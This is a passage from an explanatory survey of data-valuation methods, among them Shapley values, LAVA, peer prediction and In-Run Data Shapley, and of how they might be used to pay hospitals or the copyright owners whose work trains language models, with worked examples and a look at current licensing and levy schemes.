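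Information gain ranked the vendors almost backwards, and the paper reports that volume also did badly. Neither measure compares the data with anything, so neither can distinguish unusual data from irrelevant data.

The pool cannot always replace a validation set. On the image task, the class-wise Shapley method of Schoch and colleagues had a correlation of 0.89 when it used a clean validation set and −0.87 when it used the pool. The method relies on validation labels, and the foreign images in the pool had no meaningful label for the task.

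### LAVA and the barycentre

*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the validation set but removes the learning algorithm from the calculation. It matches the training set to the validation set so that the total distance between matched examples is as small as possible. The distance between two examples is the distance between their features plus a penalty for the distance between their labels. The method measures the distance between two labels by comparing all the training examples that have the first label with all the validation examples that have the second. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" looks like the validation cats, but the label penalty increases its distance from them.

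Solving the matching problem once gives a cost for every training example, and an example's value depends on how its cost compares with the average cost of the others. Under certain smoothness assumptions, Just and colleagues prove that a model's average error on the validation set is at most the sum of its training error, a multiple of the matching cost, and a term that is small if similar cases usually have the same label.

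This spares the contributors from agreeing on a model in advance, but they still have to agree on which patients to include in the validation set. The same is true of later methods. *SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2025) extends the approach to larger datasets and measures similarity to a "clean and curated validation set". Zhu and colleagues also compare training data with a clean reference set.

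*Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the matching idea for clients that can't share their data. The server can replace the validation set with the clients' barycentre, the distribution with the smallest total distance from all their datasets. Clients exchange artificial intermediate samples with the server instead of their own data.

A minority can have no effect on the barycentre. If A's and B's patients are alike and C's are different, the barycentre under Li and colleagues' definition, with equal weights, is A's and B's distribution. Moving it towards C would increase its distance from both A and B by the amount moved but reduce its distance from C by only that amount, so the total distance would rise. A and B therefore get perfect scores, and C gets the worst.

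*Distributionally Robust Data Valuation* takes a more cautious approach, judging data by a worst-case error designed to hold up when the population changes. That error is infeasible to compute directly, so the method estimates each example's effect on it from how much the model changes. Examples with little unique about them get low values, which should favor hospital C. But any worst-case measure requires someone to decide how different future patients might be.

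### Cross-validation

Jahagirdar and colleagues still value data by predictive performance, but they take the test cases from the training data. To score a coalition, they train on all but one of its examples and check the prediction for the one left out. They repeat this for every example in the coalition and average the results.

Retraining without each example in turn would multiply the number of models by the size of the coalition. Jahagirdar and colleagues avoid this by using kernel regression, which needs only one training run. If f is the full model's prediction for an example, y is the example's label, and a is the weight that label gets in the prediction, then the prediction without the example is (f − ay)/(1 − a). Suppose the label is +1, the full model predicts 0.1 and a is 0.2. Without the example, the prediction is (0.1 − 0.2)/0.8 = −0.125, which has the wrong sign, so the full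 model got the sign right only because it was trained on that example's label.

The method assumes that kernel regression can stand in for the model the contributors will actually use, and that the training data resembles the population. If both assumptions hold, the training set can be a better guide than a small validation set. For linear regression, Jahagirdar and colleagues prove that the expected error in a value is at most a constant times 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples, compared with 1/√k for k validation examples. Training data from a different population adds a further error that more data doesn't reduce.

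They tested the method on nine datasets with a tenth of the labels flipped, and measured the chance that a mislabelled example ranked below a clean one, which is 50% for a random ranking. They compared cross-validation with using a validation set as large as the training set. With Banzhaf values, cross-validation did better on seven of the nine datasets, for example 88% against 59% on census records. With Shapley values it did better on only two, though the differences were often small. The validation-based values came from logistic regression or a small neural network rather than kernel regression, which may explain some of the gap. Jahagirdar and colleagues suspect that kernel regression is more sensitive to nearby examples and therefore makes wrong labels easier to detect.

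The test cases change whenever the coalition does, which is a problem when contributors have different kinds of patients. Suppose hospitals A and C have the same number of records. A model trained on A's data alone is right for 80% of A's younger patients, and one trained on C's data alone is right for 90% of C's older patients. A model trained on both scores 85%. When A joins C, the score falls by 5 points, although the new model is better than C's for younger patients and no worse for older ones. A loses credit because its patients are harder to predict. This matters less for single examples drawn at random from one population, which is the case the error bound covers.

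Duplicating records should be an effective way to game this score. If a contributor submits every record twice, leaving one copy out still leaves the other in the training data, so the model has already been trained on the answer.

### Peer prediction

Economists have a standard method, peer prediction, for getting honest answers when nobody can check them. It rewards people according to how well their answers predict other people's. Chen, Shen and Zheng applied it to datasets in 2020, in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*. As *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* describes their scheme, contributor i's reward is

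log p(others' data | i's data) − log p(others' data)

This is the score from the secret-validation-set mechanism in the previous section, with the other contributors' data in place of the secret set. If the others are honest, a contributor gets the highest expected score by being honest too.

With only two contributors, the rewards are always equal. Suppose the share of patients who are ill is either 20% or 80%, and both are equally likely beforehand. Hospital 1 has one patient, who is ill, and hospital 2 has two, both ill. Hospital 1's record raises the probability of hospital 2's data from 0.34 to 0.52. Hospital 2's records raise the probability of hospital 1's data from 0.50 to 0.76. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 1.53, so each hospital gets log 1.53, or 0.42. Hospital 2 has stronger evidence, but its reward depends on predicting one record, which is easier than predicting two.

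Peer prediction always gives two datasets the same reward because the reward measures how strongly they are associated, which is the same in both directions. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* describes a case in which datasets of 400 and 300 examples would earn the same under peer prediction, but had Shapley values of 0.098 and 0.066 when a validation set was used.

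The scheme also depends on everyone sampling from the same population, as Xu, Wang and colleagues point out, and it uses the majority as the reference. Suppose hospital 1 has one patient and hospital 2 has two, all healthy, but hospital 2 wrongly records both of its patients as ill. Hospital 1 then gets a reward of −0.75 if it reports the truth and 0.42 if it lies. The guarantee of honesty still formally holds, because it concerns what hospital 1 should expect before it knows about hospital 2's errors. Once it knows, it does better to report its own patient as ill too. Xu, Wang and colleagues cite earlier results that no scheme can guarantee honesty without a ground truth if contributors may have side information about each other.

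### Leaving out a contributor's own cases

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* combines peer prediction with the Shapley value. The valuator holds back a random part of each contributor's data and runs a separate Shapley calculation on each held-back part. A contributor's reward is the sum of its Shapley values from every calculation except the one run on its own held-back data.

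Two contributors with different amounts of useful data receive different rewards, because the same tests apply to everyone apart from that one exclusion. The rewards also reflect overlap between contributors' data, because every coalition is scored on each test.

The valuator has to exclude a contributor's own cases because the contributor controls both halves of the split. A contributor could submit data that is wrong but so consistent that its training part predicts its held-back part almost perfectly. The proof that honesty is a contributor's best strategy requires validation cases that the contributor doesn't know. In the paper's experiments, contributors could raise their rewards by cheating when the sum included their own set. Jahagirdar and colleagues saw a similar effect with ordinary Data Shapley, where one of five sources received a very high value when at least three-quarters of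 its data matched the validation set.

Excluding contributors' scores on their own cases weakens symmetry. Suppose A and B add equally to every coalition in every test. Each would earn 12 points on A's held-back cases and 8 on B's, which are harder. With the exclusion, A gets only the 8 from B's test, and B gets only the 12 from A's. The paper's other fairness conditions still hold. A contributor that adds nothing gets nothing, and one whose data becomes more useful on everybody else's cases gets more.

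Efficiency also fails. If the three hospitals used accuracy as the score, the gains would be 20 points on A's cases, 20 on B's and 30 on C's. A and B would each collect 10 points from the other's test, and C would collect nothing, which leaves 50 of the 70 points unassigned. Rescaling the payments to distribute all the money would still give C nothing.

In the experiments, the valuator held back a quarter of each contributor's data and averaged the rewards over ten random splits. Honest submission was the dishonest contributor's best strategy on all three tasks reported in the main text. But when it added invented, mislabelled cases, the other two contributors' rewards fell as well as its own, because some of the invented cases ended up in its held-back set and honest data predicts them badly. Someone who cared more about hurting a competitor than about being paid could exploit this.

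### Later rounds as the test

In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' data, so it can't hold any back for validation. *CoAst* instead judges each client's contribution by how the shared model changes later in training. After each round, the server keeps only the largest 10% of each client's parameter changes in each layer of the network, and records only whether each change was up or down. The average of the clients' recorded directions determines how the shared model changes. A client's score for a round is the number of its recorded directions that match the shared model's change over the next two rounds, minus the number that don't.

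The method assumes that the model is improving over those rounds and that every client follows the rules. Looking ahead should help because the change in any single round is partly random.

The researchers gave five clients data that varied steadily in size or quality and compared each method's ranking of the clients with the true one. The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over four combinations of image dataset and model. The last column shows a method that compares each client's update with everyone's in the same round.

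| What differed between clients | *CoAst* | Shapley value with a validation set | Same-round similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Added noise | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Blur | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Masked areas | 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.40 |

The results are strong for a method without a validation set. But each client's images were a random share of the same collection, so no client had a class that the others lacked. The tests therefore don't cover Mavericks, which could easily be outvoted in the rounds that decide their scores. The scoring also affects the model, because the server combines the reduced updates. Accuracy on one dataset was 45.6% after 200 rounds, compared with 49.3% after 100 rounds of ordinary training, though it was slightly higher on two of the four combinations.

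### How the methods compare

The last column of the table covers the case where most contributors make the same mistake, for instance because they all use the same software to label their scans. Several entries follow from how the methods work and have not been tested in experiments.

| Method | What it needs | Labels | Copies | If most contributors share a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | An agreed Bayesian model and prior | Ignored in linear regression with known noise | Raise the value | Biased data still counts as informative |
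| Volume | Agreed features | Ignored | Raise the value without limit; robust volume allows about 10% | No effect from wrong labels, so no detection either |
| MMD against the pool | Mostly good data across the vendors | Not used in the basic version | Copying a whole dataset changes nothing, but extra names add weight to the pool | The pool is biased, and clean data can rank last |
| LAVA | A validation set, but no model | Compared with the validation labels | A copy gets the same value as the original | Detectable if the validation set is clean |
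| Barycentre | Clients whose data is mostly alike | Compared with the other clients' labels | Copying a whole dataset changes nothing | The majority becomes the standard |
| Cross-validation | Training data that resembles the population | Checked against the rest of the coalition | Likely to raise the value | Correct labels look like errors |
| Peer prediction | An agreed Bayesian model, one population and honest peers | Checked against the others' data | Lower the expected reward | Joining in the mistake pays |
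| Shapley values on the others' held-back cases | The same, plus data to hold back | Checked against the others' held-back cases | Lower the expected reward | Joining in the mistake pays |
| *CoAst* | Honest clients and a model that keeps improving | Only through their effect on training | Not tested | The votes favour the majority |

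## Could contributors to a large language model be paid this way?

One obstacle to using Data Shapley to pay the writers and publishers behind a large language model is the need to retrain the model on every combination of contributors' data. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) needed about four days on one processor to train GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With ten contributors, exact values would take 1,023 such runs, or about 11 years on that processor, and current models are far larger.

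The other obstacle is that a general-purpose model has no single task. Three hospitals can at least argue about the right mix of patients, but people use a language model to write code, draft letters and ask about their symptoms. Its developer would have to decide how much each use should count, mostly before knowing who the users are.

### Crediting data during a single run

Wang and colleagues avoid retraining with In-Run Data Shapley, a method that computes the values while the model trains. At each of many small training steps, the computer measures the model's loss on each text in a batch, meaning how badly the model predicts that text. It then computes each text's gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. Finally, it adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the batch's loss.

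The method treats each step as a small Shapley game in which the texts in the batch are the players. A coalition's score is how far the loss on a validation text would have dropped if the step had used only that coalition's gradients. (The paper scores the change in loss, so its formulas have the opposite sign and helpful data comes out negative.)

Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, g_z the gradient of training text z, and g_val the gradient of the validation text. A step that uses only coalition S moves the parameters by −η times the sum of its gradients. For a small move, the change in validation loss is approximately the dot product of g_val and the move, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. So

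drop in validation loss ≈ η × Σ (g_val · g_z)

where the sum runs over the texts z in S. Each text adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, so that amount is its Shapley value, and no averaging is necessary:

credit for z at this step = η × (g_val · g_z)

By additivity, a text's value for the whole run is the sum of its credits from every step that used it.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.01 and the validation gradient is (3, 1).

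| Training text | Gradient | Dot product | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 7 | 0.07 |
| 2 | (1, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −2 | −0.02 |

Text 1 pulls the parameters in nearly the direction that the validation text would, so it earns the most. Text 3 pulls against it.

Computing a separate gradient for every text would make training many times slower, but Wang and colleagues found a way to get the dot products without computing those gradients. In a standard layer, a text's gradient is built from two much shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the loss's sensitivity to the layer's outputs. For simple data, the dot product of two gradients equals the dot product of the inputs multiplied by the dot product of the sensitivities. Ordinary training already computes both lists, so the valuator only has to add the validation text to the batch. Training with this calculation took about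 as long as training without it.

The formula does not account for overlap between texts in the same batch. A more exact version subtracts a second term for how much a text's gradient duplicates the others'. Suppose the validation loss has a slope and a curvature of 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and a batch holds ten identical texts with a gradient of 1. The simple formula gives each copy 0.1, for a total of 1. The more exact one gives each copy 0.05, for a total of 0.5, which is the true drop in loss. One copy alone would get 0.095, so copying still raises the total credit, though by much less than under the simple formula. The correction also applies only to copies in the same batch, and with batches of 16, as in these experiments, two copies would rarely be in the same one. The more exact version made training about twice as slow.

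### Tests on GPT-2

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large public collection of text, after removing the copyrighted parts. In one test, they had GPT-4 write new texts that resembled passages from the training data to varying degrees. Each new text served in turn as the validation set. The table shows where the original passage ranked, on average, among about 320,000 training texts. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one text, and word overlap is a standard measure used by search engines.

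| New text | In-Run Data Shapley | Influence functions | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the passage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 2 |
| Different text on a similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

They conclude that some owners deserve a royalty even when the model's output looks nothing like their work. The ranks suggest that the method picks up more than shared wording, but the test covered only three original passages. A rank also doesn't show how much a passage contributed. A text can rank in the top 0.05% and still account for a tiny share of what the model learned.

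Another test used a passage of mathematics as the validation set. Scientific papers from arXiv accounted for a much larger share of the value than of the data. General web pages helped in the first few steps, when the model was presumably still learning basic grammar, but their total value soon turned negative and then settled near zero.

The third test was data cleaning. Wang and colleagues valued a subset of about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the Pile's own validation set, and about 16% of the texts had negative values. They removed those texts and trained again, and the new model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Many of the removed texts were junk, but they accept that others may only have been unlike the validation texts. A publisher's sound but unusual material could be removed for that reason.

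### What a single run leaves out

In-Run Data Shapley measures only the immediate effect of each text. Each training step starts from parameters shaped by all the earlier data, whereas retraining on only some contributors' data would start from scratch.

Suppose a model can learn from a set of research papers only after learning the notation from a textbook. Training on both lowers the validation loss by 10 points, and training on either one alone doesn't lower it. Retraining-based Data Shapley credits the textbook and the papers with 5 points each. If the textbook comes first in the run, In-Run Data Shapley credits the papers with all 10, because the textbook had no effect on the validation loss when the model trained on it.

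The order of the data also affects pay. The ordinary Shapley value averages over every order in which contributors could join, but a training run has only one order. Wang and colleagues found that values shrink towards zero as training goes on, so a text used late in training earns less. They present this as useful detail about how models learn, but it is a problem for payment because two identical essays could earn different amounts. Random shuffling would average out the differences for a newspaper with 100,000 articles, but not for someone who wrote one essay. A developer who controlled the order could also favour a supplier.

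On the other hand, in-run values describe the model that the developer sells. Retraining averages values over models that nobody will use, and the randomness of training can obscure the values of single examples. In-run values are fixed for a given run, although a second run would produce different ones.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers often use Adam, a training method that rescales the step for each parameter. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a version of Adam but scored the data with the formula for plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses that mismatch.

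The validation set is a harder problem because it has to be available before training starts, which *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists as a key limitation. Additivity helps a little, since a developer could score each text separately on mathematics, code and conversation, then weight the scores after seeing how people use the model. But there would be no scores for a use that nobody anticipated. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model at intervals during training and approximating the values later, so that the validation set could be chosen after training.

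### Fine-tuning on people's preferences

Fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose, done after the main training run. One common kind uses pairs of answers to the same question, with the answer people preferred labelled in each pair. In *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann (2025) show how to value several sources of such preferences after training on each source only once.

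They rely on a known property of Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method for this kind of training. If training on source i runs to its ideal end point, the model's probability πᵢ of giving answer y to question x satisfies

log πᵢ(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + rᵢ(x, y)/β + constant

Here π₀ is the model before fine-tuning, rᵢ is how strongly the source's preferences favour the answer, and β controls how closely the model must stay to π₀. The constant is the same for every answer to a question. If the developer trains on several sources one after another, each source adds its own rᵢ/β. So the model for a coalition S satisfies

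log π_S(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + Σ [log πᵢ(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] + constant

where the sum runs over the sources in S. Everything on the right comes from the original model and the models trained on one source each. Nine sources therefore need nine training runs instead of 511. Other researchers had already combined language models in this way, which they call language model arithmetic.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Training on one source makes the first answer three times as likely as the second, and training on another makes it twice as likely. The model for both sources should then be six times as likely to give the first answer as the second.

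Real training stops before the ideal end point, so Tamine and colleagues tested the shortcut in a later version of the paper. They used four small language models and coalitions of three, six and nine sources. For each coalition, they compared the calculated preferences with those of a model trained on the sources in turn. The differences were at most twice as large as those between two training runs that differed only in their random seed. That is a good result given the computation the shortcut saves, but it doesn't show how much the final Shapley values would change.

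The shortcut imitates training on one source after another, and it is an open question how closely this matches training on the pooled data. The results can differ when sources overlap. If two contributors submit the same preferences, each favouring an answer by three to one, the formula adds their effects and the combined odds become nine to one. The ideal end point of pooled training would still be three to one, because a second copy of the same data doesn't change it.

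The valuator also has to choose how to judge the answers. In the paper's first experiment, with four sources, Tamine and colleagues scored the answers to 128 questions with one automatic judge of helpfulness and another of harmlessness. A source called Evol-Instruct had a positive value for helpfulness but the most negative value of the four for harmlessness. Whether its owner should be paid depends on how much weight the developer gives each judge. With nine sources and three judges of general quality, the values agreed better across judges.

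### Pricing by the token

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* gives Shapley values a smaller role. Its price for a source is

base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + β × quality score)

The quality score runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how much it affects payment. By default, Shapley values account for a fifth of the score. The rest comes from leave-one-out values, a faster estimate of influence, and statistics of the text such as how predictable its words are. With β set to 1, the best source earns only twice as much per token as the worst, so payment still depends mostly on how much text a source supplies. The method doesn't credit individual tokens, despite the paper's emphasis on them.

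There is little evidence so far. The pilot had 12 training examples in each of three subjects and used a simple classifier in place of the language model. Shapley values alone had an average rank correlation of −0.04 with the reference ranking. The reference was a leave-one-out ranking from the same classifier, so the result is weak evidence for or against Shapley values.

### A royalty on each output

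*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* removes the need to choose a validation set in advance. Each time a customer pays for a text or picture, the valuator measures how likely models trained on different coalitions of copyright owners would have been to produce it. A coalition's score is

v(S) = log [p_S(output) / p_∅(output)]

where p_S is the probability under a model trained on the coalition's works as well as public-domain material, and p_∅ is the probability under a model trained on public-domain material alone. An owner's royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the sum of everybody's, with negative values counted as zero.

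Suppose owner A's works make an output 8 times as likely, B's make it twice as likely, and both together make it 32 times as likely. In logarithms to base 2, the scores are 3, 1 and 5. A adds 3 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 3.5, and B's is 1.5. If the customer pays a dollar and the developer passes it all on, A gets 70 cents and B gets 30.

The test cases are then whatever customers buy, so nobody has to forecast the mix. This resembles the data market in which the buyer supplies the validation set, and it probably comes closest to solving the second obstacle. But a likely output isn't necessarily a good one, so an owner whose data makes a wrong answer more likely still earns a royalty when a customer pays for that answer.

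The researchers tried the scheme on paintings, logos and text. For text, they trained a 410-million-parameter language model on general web pages, then fine-tuned it on combinations of five collections, each representing one owner. When the output was a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts got the highest value, and a collection of full medical papers also scored well. Wikipedia had a small positive value. The proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value, and much of that text was not in English.

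They also had an image model generate Coca-Cola and DHL logos, but the four brands counted as owners were Google, Sprite, Starbucks and Vodafone. The owners' shares of the royalty were nearly equal. The researchers consider this right because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. The result also shows a weakness in the formula, which pays out the entire royalty however little the owners contributed. A better rule would pay them less when their works barely affected the output.

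Using the logarithm also affects how much each contributor is paid. If the valuator used the increase in probability itself, the scores in the example would be 7, 1 and 31, and B's share would rise from 30% to 40%. The researchers say the logarithm is a proxy for the unknown revenue each coalition could have earned. They also concede that efficiency loses its meaning once the values become ratios, and suggest that other semivalues might suit royalties better.

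They assume owners are honest but note that an owner could inflate its share by submitting copies and might also gain by splitting its data, as in the shell company attack that Lee and colleagues described. They expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners, since small sources would get tiny, noisy shares. The valuator could save computation by calculating shares for a sample of the day's outputs and applying the averages to the day's revenue.

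There also has to be a rule for the developer's share. The paper sketches one that treats the developer as an extra player, without whom no coalition has any value. If the owners' contributions add up, the developer gets exactly half, because each owner is equally likely to come before or after the developer in a random ordering of the players. Alternatively, the developer can announce a percentage.

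The paper suggests using In-Run Data Shapley, which seems a natural way to reduce the computation these royalties require. It can't be applied directly, because customers request their outputs after training has finished, so the valuator would have to rely on saved copies of the model.

### When there are a million owners

The training data for a model trained on the public web has a very large number of owners, and the more there are, the less each one's data is worth. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) work out how fast the value falls by fixing one owner's data and adding other owners drawn at random from the same population.

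When the owner joins a coalition of k others, its data makes up roughly nᵢ/(k × n̄) of the pool, where nᵢ is its number of examples and n̄ is the average for the other owners. The score changes by about that fraction times cᵢ, which measures how far the owner's data differs from everyone else's in a way that affects the score. Averaging over all coalition sizes gives

φᵢ ≈ (nᵢ/n̄) × cᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

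for I owners. The sum in brackets grows like the logarithm of I, so the value shrinks like (log I)/I. It falls about 53-fold as the number of owners rises from 100 to 10,000, and about 3,600-fold by the time there are a million. If the owner's data matches the average, cᵢ is zero and the value shrinks faster still.

A smaller value needs a more precise estimate. For the usual method of sampling random orders, the analysis guarantees accurate values only if the number of samples per owner grows faster than I²/(log I)², where I is the number of owners. For a million owners, that expression is about five billion. In a synthetic test with up to 3,500 owners, the sampling errors fell faster than the guarantee implies.

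The analysis isn't specific to language models, and its assumption that a coalition's score depends only on the mix of its data fits them badly, because they also improve with more data. Still, the practical conclusion would be hard to avoid under any rule that pays out a fixed sum. If a million owners shared $100 million equally, each would get $100, which wouldn't cover much computation or paperwork.

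### How contributors are paid now

Neither the royalty proposal nor the token-pricing paper reports paying any owner by Shapley scores. Both tested their formulas on public datasets.

Actual payments mostly come from negotiation. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) is a running list of licences and other agreements between copyright owners and AI companies. In a licence, the two sides settle a price without having to agree on how much the data improved the model. The price depends more on bargaining power than on contribution, and small owners rarely get to negotiate.

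Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, over books it had taken from pirate libraries, pays about $3,000 per book, regardless of the book's popularity. The payment compensates for the copying, so nobody has to calculate what the model learned from each book.

GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, uses no text without a licence. According to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, the project has in effect "reinvented a levy by contract". But a contract can't compel anyone to take part, and the large commercial developers with most of the revenue would not join voluntarily.

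Open Future's discussion paper *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes compulsory payment. Companies that sell access to AI models in the European Union would pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund if the models learned from publicly available content. In return, owners could no longer forbid training on such content, although paywalled content would stay outside the scheme. Most of the fund would go to creators and rightholders through collecting societies, and a fixed share would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Open Future argues that individual licences can't cover most of this content because they are agreed between the largest developers and the largest rightholders.

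A study for the European Parliament (2025) also favours a compulsory licence, with a regulator setting the royalty rate. It found this best for overall welfare under most of the assumptions it tested, and warned that licensing markets alone could lead to high transaction costs and too little training data.

A compulsory fund settles how much developers pay, but somebody still has to divide the money. Shapley values might help divide it among whole categories of work. With news, books, reference works and code as the contributors, there would be 15 coalitions. A valuator could train small models on each coalition's data and score them on a sample of user requests. Collecting societies could then divide each category's money by simpler rules. The values from small models might not carry over to large ones. They would also depend on how the valuator defined the categories, since splitting books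 into fiction and non-fiction could raise the total for books, just as hospital A gained by registering twice.
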